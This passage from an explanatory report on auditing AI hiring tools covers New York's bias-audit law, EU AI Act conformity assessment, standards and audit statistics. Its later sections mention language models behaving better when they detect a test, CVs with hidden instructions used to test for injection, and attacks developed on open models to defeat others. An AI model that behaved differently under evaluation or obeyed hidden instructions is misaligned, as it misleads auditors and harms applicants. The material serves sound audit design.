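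A large sample can have the opposite problem. If 50,000 men and 50,000 women applied and the tool selected 48% of the men and 47% of the women, the ratio would be 0.98 and z would be about 3.2, so the gap would be small but almost certainly not due to chance.

These figures do not show why the gap arose or whether the men and women were equally qualified. They also do not establish unlawful discrimination, since the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

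### Who counts as selected

The auditor can get very different ratios from the same 350 applicants:

| Who counts as "selected" | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants on the first screen of the ranking | 25 (12.5%) | 10 (6.7%) | 0.53 |
| Applicants ranked high enough for an interview | 60 (30%) | 30 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Applicants whom recruiters invited | 56 (28%) | 36 (24%) | 0.86 |
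| Applicants with scores above the median | 104 (52%) | 71 (47%) | 0.91 |

The first row is the most informative if recruiters rarely scroll down. The third row measures the tool and the recruiters together, and here the recruiters partly corrected the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process.

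The last row shows the scoring rate. The hiring tool only scores and ranks people, so the employer could argue that this is the only calculation it needs. It would then publish 0.91, even though women are much rarer among the highest scores, which decide who gets an interview. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticise this measure because it does not capture differences across the whole range of scores and so cannot reliably detect bias. They work for Holistic AI, which carries out these audits.

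Missing data can matter as much as the definition. Suppose another 50 people applied for the sales jobs without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool selected none, the selection rate for women would be 30 of 200, or 15%. If it selected all 50, the rate would be 80 of 200, or 40%. The men's rate is 30%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.33. These are the extreme cases, but an auditor who publishes only 0.67 hides the uncertainty.

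### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

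The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. They might have had no such tool, decided their tool was not covered, or put the report where nobody could find it. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere in the job market.

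Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. One reason may be that employers withheld worse results, as interviews with 16 experts and practitioners for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), suggest. According to *Null Compliance*, auditors said in these interviews that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The auditors' accounts don't measure the market, but they are consistent with the published ratios. *Auditing Work* concludes that the law has failed to create an effective auditing regime.

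Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is closer to the earlier result than it seems, because a single audit can contain more than twenty ratios, and one low ratio is enough to count it in the 53%. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

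The audits also had basic faults. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Auditors had often left some groups out when they chose the group for comparison. In 83% of the audits, sex or race data were missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated ranges like the one for the 50 extra applicants and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the share would have been 28%.

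Some of the test data had no clear connection to the tool's real effects. In one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores don't differ between groups on average, so such an audit would tend to find little bias in any tool.

Companies that do the audits have found problems too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the difficulties they had with data requirements, the choice of demographic groups and the impact ratios themselves while building software for Eticas to run the required tests.

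### Enforcement

The city can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement has relied mainly on complaints. The State Comptroller's critical audit of December 2025 covered the two years to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, reviewed documents and made test calls to the city's complaints line. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

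The Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations, while the department found one. The team's findings concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the publication of results. But the 32 companies under review came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so reviewing them could not identify employers that used a covered tool without publishing an audit.

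The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because few people know whether a tool has scored them, and most of the test complaints were misrouted. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting Group, another company that does these audits, report that the department declined to study why there were so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them.

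In 2026 the department gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money, more staff and a research division. The law firm WilmerHale's alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The city has also passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). These changes make stricter enforcement more likely, but they are not evidence that employers now comply with the bias audit law.

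### Coverage and the case for a narrow test

Local Law 144 specifies the calculation in detail but mostly leaves employers to decide whether they have to do it. Two employers can use the same tool, and one may need an audit while the other does not because it gives the score less weight. Outsiders usually cannot check how much weight an employer gives the score.

Employers also have a reason to decide that they are exempt. A published ratio of 0.67 could draw the attention of the EEOC or help a rejected applicant sue. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine for a year at $547,500, while a federal case or a private lawsuit could cost much more. An employer with a poor result may therefore risk less by publishing nothing.

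Coverage, like fairness, needs criteria that evidence can confirm or rule out. For the hiring tool, the earlier criterion that a recruiter opens every application before rejecting it could also apply here, and the 29 unopened applications would settle whether the law covers the tool. The city could also require every employer that uses scoring software to register it and give its reasons for claiming an exemption. The department could then learn something from a missing audit. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws also require employers to submit their audits to a public archive.

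There are good arguments for the narrow test itself. If Ames and Brandt use the same data and the same definition of "selected", they should get the same ratio, even if they disagree about what fairness means. The calculation follows federal guidelines that employers already know, and it is cheap enough to repeat every year. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* argues that a precise scope also makes auditors' work easier to compare, but warns that overly restrictive requirements can turn an audit into a box-ticking exercise.

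There is even a case for having no pass mark. In the rule's example of a CV-screening tool, the only impact ratio below 0.8 is the one for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. With a strict limit of 0.8, the tool would have failed because of one person. The auditor could also have left the group out, since it made up less than 2% of the applicants, and the tool would then have passed.

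The impossible ratios above 1 show that even a fixed formula does not guarantee consistent audits. Outsiders can spot and correct that error if they have the underlying numbers, but they have no audit to correct when an employer decides it does not need one.

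## Worked example: a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

In Germany, the hiring tool falls under the EU's AI Act instead of Local Law 144. The Act covers much more than bias, but it does not require a calculation like the impact ratio. Makers of most high-risk systems for uses such as hiring may also assess their own products.

### Why the hiring tool is high-risk

The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a machine (Annex I), or if its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III. Those uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

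The Act has an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as a program that only sorts incoming documents into folders. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates them from their personal data. The hiring tool does this with every applicant, so its maker cannot claim the exemption.

Coverage under the EU AI Act depends on what the maker intends the tool for, whereas in New York it depends on how much weight an employer gives the score. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, the Commission's draft guidelines require the maker to assess the intended purpose before sale, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Having recruiters make the final decision does not exempt the software company, because human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems.

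### What the provider has to do

The Act calls the software company the "provider" and the employer the "deployer". These are the provider's main duties:

| Article | Duty | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Find out whether career gaps lower scores unfairly |
| 10 | Use suitable, representative data | Check that the data reflect German applicants |
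| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Describe the design, data and tests |
| 12 | Build in automatic logs | Record each ranking |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions | Explain what the scores mean and when they are unreliable |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Let recruiters overrule a score |
| 15 | Achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test the scores, including on unusual CVs |
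| 17 | Run a quality management system | Write down who tests and approves new versions |

The provider also has to monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents. The employer has duties of its own, such as assigning competent people to oversee the tool. If recruiters in Germany left applications unopened, the employer could be at fault even if the tool met the requirements.

### Two routes of conformity assessment

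Before selling the tool, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets EU requirements. Article 43 offers two routes.

Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and uses the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements. It also confirms that the tool's development and monitoring plan match the documentation.

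Under the other route (Annex VII), a notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by a member state, does the assessment. It examines the quality management system and the documentation, can demand more evidence or run its own tests on the system, and can refuse a certificate.

Of the systems covered by Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can require assessment by a notified body. They require it if the relevant harmonised standards do not exist or the provider has not applied them in full. For other uses, including hiring, Article 43 prescribes internal control. The software company therefore assesses the hiring tool itself, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.

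In ISO's terms, this is a first-party audit, whereas New York requires an independent auditor. German authorities can later demand the documentation and investigate, but at the time of purchase the employer has only the seller's own assurance. An employer that wants an outside opinion has to commission an audit.

### From 11 requirements to 66 checks

An assessor has to turn the Act's articles into checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 checks.

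The researchers, from institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, used the seven principles of the EU's expert group on AI only as headings for sorting duties scattered across the Act. They then added four headings for duties the principles cover only in part: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping.

Next, the researchers split each requirement into smaller parts and looked for accepted ways to check them. Their sources included ISO standards, the EU's data protection law and a manual from ISACA, an association for IT auditors. When these did not describe a technical procedure, they used scientific papers. They cite the source of each check.

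Buscemi and colleagues label every check as either a control, which covers procedures and documents as a process audit does, or a test of how the system behaves. They also label whether the check concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. All seven checks on human oversight are controls. One is whether people can supervise the system and intervene. An auditor could assess this by planting wrong recommendations, as in the earlier test of the New York recruiters. But the mapping does not require this, so an auditor could also accept a manual and an "override" button as evidence.

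A case study applies the mapping to one system, which the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on its vehicles' internal networks. The entries for some checks describe completed work. For example, engineers ran early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with manipulated messages. Other entries are instructions, such as to make sure that a simpler set of rules takes over if the model fails. The case study does not compare any result with a threshold, so the system neither passes nor fails. The exercise shows that the list can organise an assessment, but not that two assessors would reach the same verdict.

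Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a non-exhaustive, non-binding starting point that others can adapt. They also say that it adds no obligations to the Act, which is doubtful. One check is for an independent ethics committee or officer, and another is for tracking of energy use. They cite Articles 27 and 40 as the legal basis, but Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and Article 40 concerns standards. Neither obliges the maker of a hiring tool to appoint an ethics committee. An auditor who turned all 66 checks into criteria could fail a lawful product, as could one who applied the extra criteria for the New York law.

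### Article 15, from wording to verdict

For Article 15, the mapping has seven checks:

- stress testing with heavy loads or unusual cases
- detecting changes in the data over time
- deliberately causing faults to see whether the system recovers
- backup components
- simulated attacks
- handing control to a human if the system fails
- calibration, or whether the system's confidence matches its performance.

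None of the checks has a pass mark, and several only record whether someone has done the test. The calibration check is whether confidence scores are "appropriately aligned" with performance, which repeats the law's vague word "appropriate".

Calibration is also the only one of the seven that deals with accuracy, and it is not enough. Suppose a score of 34 means a 34% chance that the applicant is qualified. If 34% of all applicants are qualified, a tool that gave everyone a 34 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking them. Another part of the mapping calls for evidence of performance but again sets no minimum.

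The software company therefore has to derive its own criteria. Suppose it tests the tool on 2,000 German applications and gets the same totals as in New York. A panel judges 680 applicants qualified, and the tool ranks 510 high enough for an interview, including 408 of the qualified ones. The company can describe this result in at least three ways:

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
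| Overall accuracy: how often the tool agrees with the panel | (408 + 1,218) / 2,000 | 81% |
| Precision: how many of the applicants it puts forward are qualified | 408 / 510 | 80% |
| Recall: how many of the qualified applicants it puts forward | 408 / 680 | 60% |

The 1,218 are unqualified applicants whom the tool correctly ranked low. Its overall accuracy is 81%, compared with 66% for a tool that rejected everyone. Recall matters more than accuracy to qualified applicants, because it accounts for the 272 of them the tool overlooks.

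The company chooses recall and looks for a defensible minimum. Suppose experienced recruiters who work without the tool find 70% of the qualified applicants, so the company requires the tool to do at least as well. It then sets criteria for the rest of the article in the same way:

| Wording of Article 15 | What the law leaves open | Criterion | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate level of accuracy" | The metric and the minimum | Recall of at least 70% | 60%: not met |
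| Instructions declare the accuracy and the metrics | Which metrics to declare | The manual gives all three figures | All three given: met |
| "As resilient as possible" to errors and faults | Which errors, and how much effort is enough | A new CV layout changes the interview decision for at most 10 of 500 applicants | 9 of 500: met |
| Security "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | Which attacks, and how much protection | None of 100 CVs with hidden instructions gets a higher score | None: met |
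| Performs "consistently" throughout its life | How much decline is acceptable | A plan to retest every quarter and withdraw the tool if recall drops below 70% | Plan in place: met |

Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy and security and asks for robustness that is "as resilient as possible", so the company has to decide what is enough for all three. The shortfall in recall is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 64%. The tool fails one criterion, so the verdict is that it does not comply with Article 15.

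The tool would have passed if the minimum had been 55%. The company could also lower the score needed for an interview, which would raise recall but probably reduce precision. Under internal control, nobody outside the company reviews these choices before the tool goes on sale.

### How harmonised standards fill the gaps

EU product laws have worked in a similar way since 1985. The law sets "essential requirements" in general terms, and standards supply the technical details. The Commission requests a standard, a European standards body writes it, and the Commission checks the result. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette.

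When a provider follows a cited standard, authorities must assume that its product complies with the law, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. An authority can rebut this *presumption of conformity* by showing that the product falls short. Providers may use their own criteria instead of the standards, but they must justify them.

If a cited standard on accuracy required a recall of 70% for hiring software, the company could no longer choose 55% and still rely on the presumption of conformity. Whether any standard will contain such a number is uncertain. Galisai (2026) points out that AI is hard to standardise because its behaviour can vary, depends on data and changes over time, and because evaluation methods are immature. Galisai proposes general standards that define the process and the evidence, with separate profiles that set the thresholds for each sector. Without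 a profile for hiring, a provider could follow every general standard and still have to choose its own minimum recall.

The European Commission wants standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act in February 2025 and found several problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

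### EN 18286, the first standard

The first of these standards to be finished was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It comes from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, whose joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), shows what it covers:

- management: identifying the legal requirements, assigning responsibilities, and providing staff and resources
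- development: handling risks, designing and testing the system, managing data and writing the documentation
- operation: supervising suppliers, controlling changes, monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents
- review: checking whether the quality management system works and improving it.

Annex ZA sets out how the standard relates to the Act's requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) names Article 17, on quality management, as the main requirement. Another annex covers consulting people about fundamental rights. It is "informative", meaning it is guidance rather than a requirement.

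The Official Journal has cited EN 18286. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists one harmonised standard, on quality management, as published that month. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives the date as 14 October and the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Some older pages, such as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), still describe the citation as expected.

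The software company can therefore use EN 18286 to gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not give it one, because the Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 has a different concept of risk and a different objective. But EN 18286 does not specify whether a recall of 60% is "appropriate". Under either standard, the company could follow its own testing procedure and still set the minimum recall at 55%.

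### Late standards and a later deadline

The Commission's request covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. According to the European Parliament, the Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 all the standards except EN 18286 were still in development.

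Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to finish their AI Act standards by the end of 2026. One measure lets them publish a draft directly after a positive vote at the public consultation stage, which saves time but removes a later opportunity to object.

The EU responded by postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026, changed the dates as follows:

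| Systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation lists the late standards as one reason for the delay. Without them, each provider would have had to work out alone what "appropriate" means, and authorities in different countries might have disagreed with the answers. But the delay also leaves applicants without the Act's high-risk protections for another 16 months.

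In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU has only postponed the problem and that most of the changes are cosmetic. Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, which more time would not fix. The delay helps an auditor only if the remaining standards arrive before the new dates and contain criteria specific enough to test. The software company would be unwise to wait, since it can already measure recall and record why it chose its minimum.

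### The dispute over private standards bodies

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was failing to ensure openness and accountability in how CEN and CENELEC write the standards. The complaint relies on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The group argues that people should not be able to write rules with legal effect anonymously, and that a few large companies dominate the work.

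Outsiders cannot easily check who writes the standards. The committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not receive the committee's agendas and minutes directly and held no documents on the experts' affiliations. On CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, officials could see only which national standards body had appointed each expert.

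The Commission defends the system by arguing that writing technical specifications requires people who know how companies build these products. Private companies are also the main users of the standards, so standards they could not apply would be of little use. The Commission attends the meetings as an observer and can refuse to cite a bad standard. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public consultation, and member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

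The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses in standards work. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in all the committee's working groups and, according to CEN-CENELEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for that standard. However, the Commission acknowledges that these organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

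The evidence on whether industry dominates the committee is inconclusive. The Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. But it also says it has no official statistics, and the membership list does not show professional affiliations, so the public cannot verify the figure. Even a verified head count would not show who wrote the text or had time to attend every meeting.

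The two sides also disagree about when the public should gain access. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so there is no overriding public interest in releasing drafts and minutes. By that reasoning, the public is now entitled to read EN 18286. But minutes are most useful before the citation, when people can see who proposed a choice and still challenge it.

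On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request adds pressure, but the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply.

The objection to private bodies setting standards is weak when the standard covers the format of logs, and stronger when it covers how many mistakes are acceptable. Engineers can determine how to measure recall, but choosing the minimum recall is a value judgement, because it means weighing applicants' chances against employers' costs.

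One solution would be for a public authority to set such thresholds and for the standards bodies to define the tests. Article 41 of the Act already allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if suitable standards are missing, and these would also give a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

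## Choosing tests, evidence and access

Once the criteria are settled, the auditor decides how to gather evidence on each one. Suppose an outside auditor wants to check the software company's claim that the hiring tool finds 60% of qualified German applicants. The auditor could read the company's test report, redo the calculation from its data, or run the tool on new applications. Reading the report takes an afternoon, but the auditor has to trust the company. New tests could take weeks, but the company would have much less influence over the result.

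### Six audit procedures

| Procedure | Example for the hiring tool | What it can show | Effort | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting documents | Read the rules for approving a new version | What the company planned and recorded | Hours | Staff may ignore the rules, or may have written them for the audit |
| Interviewing | Ask recruiters when they overrule the tool | How people understand their work | An hour or two per person | People forget, or repeat what their manager wants to hear |
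| Observing | Watch a recruiter handle a morning's applications | How someone works on that day | A day or more | People take more care when someone is watching |
| Repeating a calculation | Recompute the impact ratio from the raw data | Whether the figure follows from the data | Hours, once the data are ready | The arithmetic can be right and the data wrong |
| Sampling records | Compare the logs for 200 rejections | How often a step happened over a period | Days | Logs can have gaps, and opening a file is not the same as reading it |
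| Testing the system | Score pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name | How the tool treats the chosen inputs | Days or weeks | The inputs or the version may differ from those in real use |

Evidence is generally stronger if the auditor obtains it directly or if it comes from someone with no stake in the result. Weaker evidence is still useful for deciding where to look. A recruiter might mention that nobody gets to the bottom of the applicant list on Mondays. That proves little, but the auditor can sample extra rejections from Mondays. The auditor should report these extra cases separately, because adding them to a random sample would exaggerate the overall failure rate.

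The source of a sample also limits what an auditor can find. If the auditor draws rejections from the tool's log, the sample will miss applications that never reached the log. To find those, the auditor could start from the confirmation emails that applicants received and look for each application in the log.

If the auditee has already tested the system, the auditor can check that work instead of starting again. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body for AI developers, describes three ways to do so:

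- **Replication** means running the same tests again. It can expose coding errors, or a model whose answers change with slight changes in wording. But it takes time and computing power, and a model's answers vary from run to run anyway.
- **A methodology review** examines whether a test measures what the developer claims. For example, a hacking contest may measure skill at puzzles instead of skill at real attacks. The reviewer does not run the test, so errors in the way the developer carried it out can go unnoticed.
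- **A holistic review** follows the argument from the test results to the decision to release a model, and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

All three work within the developer's own approach, so an auditor who wants to know whether a different test would produce a different result has to design that test.

### Design and operation of a control

A control is a step meant to prevent or catch a problem, such as requiring a recruiter to open every application before the employer rejects it. The auditor needs to know whether the control would work if people followed it, and whether they did follow it.

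To judge the design, the auditor can follow a single application through the process. If the tool lets a recruiter reject fifty people with one click, the rule depends entirely on the recruiter's discipline. The design is stronger if the tool blocks a rejection until someone opens the application. One application is enough to learn how the control works, but to learn whether it worked all year, the auditor samples records from the whole period. In the earlier sample, nobody had opened 29 of the 200 rejected applications, or 14.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the unopened share of all rejections that quarter is about 10% to 20%.

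The software company's bias check had the opposite problem. Staff followed the procedure, but its limit of 0.65 was too lenient.

It therefore makes sense to examine the design first. If a control could not work, sampling a year of records would only show how consistently people carried out a useless step. For an automated control, a few tests may be enough if there is also evidence that the software did not change during the year. A manual control can fail on any day, so it needs a larger sample.

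### The audit risk model

No audit can rule out every fault, so the auditor has to decide how great a risk of missing one is acceptable. Financial auditors use this model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious fault arises. Control risk is the chance that the auditee's own checks fail to catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a serious fault occurs and neither the auditee nor the auditor catches it.

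Suppose the fault is that the New York employer rejects at least 5% of unsuccessful applicants without anyone opening their applications. Recruiters are busy, so the auditor puts the inherent risk at 80%. The employer does spot checks, and the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that they would miss the fault. If the target for audit risk is 5%, then:

detection risk = 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125

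The auditor's own tests may therefore miss the fault at most 12.5% of the time. If exactly 5% of rejections were unread, a random sample of 41 would contain none of them about 12% of the time, so 41 is just enough. Other estimates would lead to other samples:

| Inherent risk | Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Rejections to sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 27.8% | 25 |
| 80% | 50% | 12.5% | 41 |
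| 80% | 100% (the auditor gives the employer's checks no credit) | 6.25% | 55 |

The first two columns are judgments. Nobody has counted how often employers with such tools reject applicants without reading their applications, so an auditor who wanted less work could choose lower percentages. Many auditors use "high", "medium" and "low" instead, which avoids false precision but makes it harder to see how the estimate affects the sample. With either method, the auditor should record the reasons for the estimates and check how much the sample would grow under more pessimistic assumptions.

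Multiplying the risks also assumes that the detection risk holds for faults the employer's checks have missed. Suppose the log marks an application as opened whenever the ranking loads. If the spot checks and the auditor both rely on that log, both will miss the fault, and the audit risk could be as high as 40%.

Even if the estimates are right, an audit risk of 5% means that more than 5% of clean results would be wrong. In 100 audits like this one, 40 employers would have a fault that their own checks had missed. The auditor would find 35 of these faults and miss 5. The other 60 employers would have no fault left to find, so 5 of the 65 clean results, or 7.7%, would be wrong.

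### How many tests support a claim

In the assessment under Article 15, none of the 100 CVs with hidden instructions got a higher score. But if the attack worked 2% of the time, a test of 100 CVs would still have about a 13% chance of missing it. The software company can claim with 95% confidence only that the attack works less than about 3% of the time.

To support a claim of "under 1%", the auditor works out how many clean results would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were 1%. Each test would then have a 99% chance of passing, and the chance that *n* independent tests all pass would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. This falls below 5% at 299 tests:

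0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495

If one test fails, the claim needs 473 tests in total. The auditor now has to show that a tool with a 1% failure rate would be unlikely to fail as few as one test:

0.99^473 + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99^472 ≈ 0.0498

With two failures, the number rises to 628. Stricter claims are also expensive, as "under 0.1%" requires 2,995 tests without a failure.

The auditor has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If an auditor plans 299 tests but extends the series to 473 if exactly one fails, a tool with a true failure rate of 1% has two chances to pass. It would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

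### When tests differ from real use

These numbers hold only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the claim covers. Suppose the tool never fails on CVs with ordinary layouts, which make up 90% of applications, but fails on a fifth of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 2%, but an auditor who tests only ordinary layouts will see no failures, whether they run 299 tests or 29,900.

The tests also have to be independent. If the auditor makes 299 CVs by changing the names on ten originals, the results provide little more evidence than ten tests would. Random sampling is even less informative when there is an attacker, because an attacker who finds one CV that fools the tool can use the same trick every time.

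Real use also changes after launch. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that people adapt to a system's outputs and find new uses for it. Applicants might learn which words raise their scores. Different groups, such as teachers planning lessons and programmers writing code, can also use one model so differently that an average hides problems within a group. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore propose treating an audit as a continuing statistical estimate of how likely a system is to violate its requirements.

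Language models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI that demonstrated this. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even thousands of passed tests may not show how it behaves in ordinary use. An auditor can make tests more realistic, compare the results with logs from real use, or look inside the model for signs of the difference. The last two require more access than the ability to query the model.

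### Levels of access

An auditor's choice of procedures depends on what the auditee makes available:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Permission to enter inputs and see the results | Tests of behaviour |
| Some internals ("grey-box") | Limited data from inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to possible words | More efficient searches for failures |
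| Full internals ("white-box") | The model's parameters and calculations, and permission to retrain it | Stronger attacks, and tests for hidden abilities |
| Training records ("outside-the-box") | Data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | The causes of a fault, and the developer's decisions |
| Staff | Interviews and everyday contact | Unwritten practice, and problems nobody thought to ask about |

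Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors cannot rigorously audit a system from its outputs alone. A system has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. The auditor also cannot tell whether a harmless answer comes from the model or from a filter around it. A company that knows the test questions can correct its system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its answers does not solve these problems, because the explanation may not match how the model reached the answer.

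An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. Casper and colleagues report that researchers created some of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models, whose internals they could see, and then transferring them. An auditor can also retrain a model on a few examples to see whether a dangerous ability the developer suppressed comes back.

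Examining a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, testing a chatbot's outputs can reveal cases where it adapts its answers to a user's politics, but cannot show that it never does. An auditor would have stronger evidence that it doesn't if nothing in the model's internal calculations distinguished conservative users from liberal ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting internals are still imperfect.

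Auditors can find other faults in training records. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues also note that an auditor who has seen the developer's own test results can focus on what the developer did not test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for testing outputs. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results show how the actual system behaves, the method works for any kind of model, and auditors can easily repeat it. Black-box testing also exposes less confidential information than deeper access would. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, which is compatible with treating it as a minimum. The two papers differ on when further access is worth its cost and risk.

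### What more access buys

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this with three simulated audits. They trained small programs to do each audit and varied the number of queries allowed, the amount of access to the model's internals, and the size of the auditing program.

In the first simulation, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditing program, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. For the hiring tool's impact ratio, an auditor should therefore ask for more applications before asking for the model's parameters.

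In the second simulation, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions could do no better than guess, however many queries they made. With access to all the internal layers, the average score rose to about 0.7, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. More access helped here because faking the intermediate steps is harder than swapping an answer.

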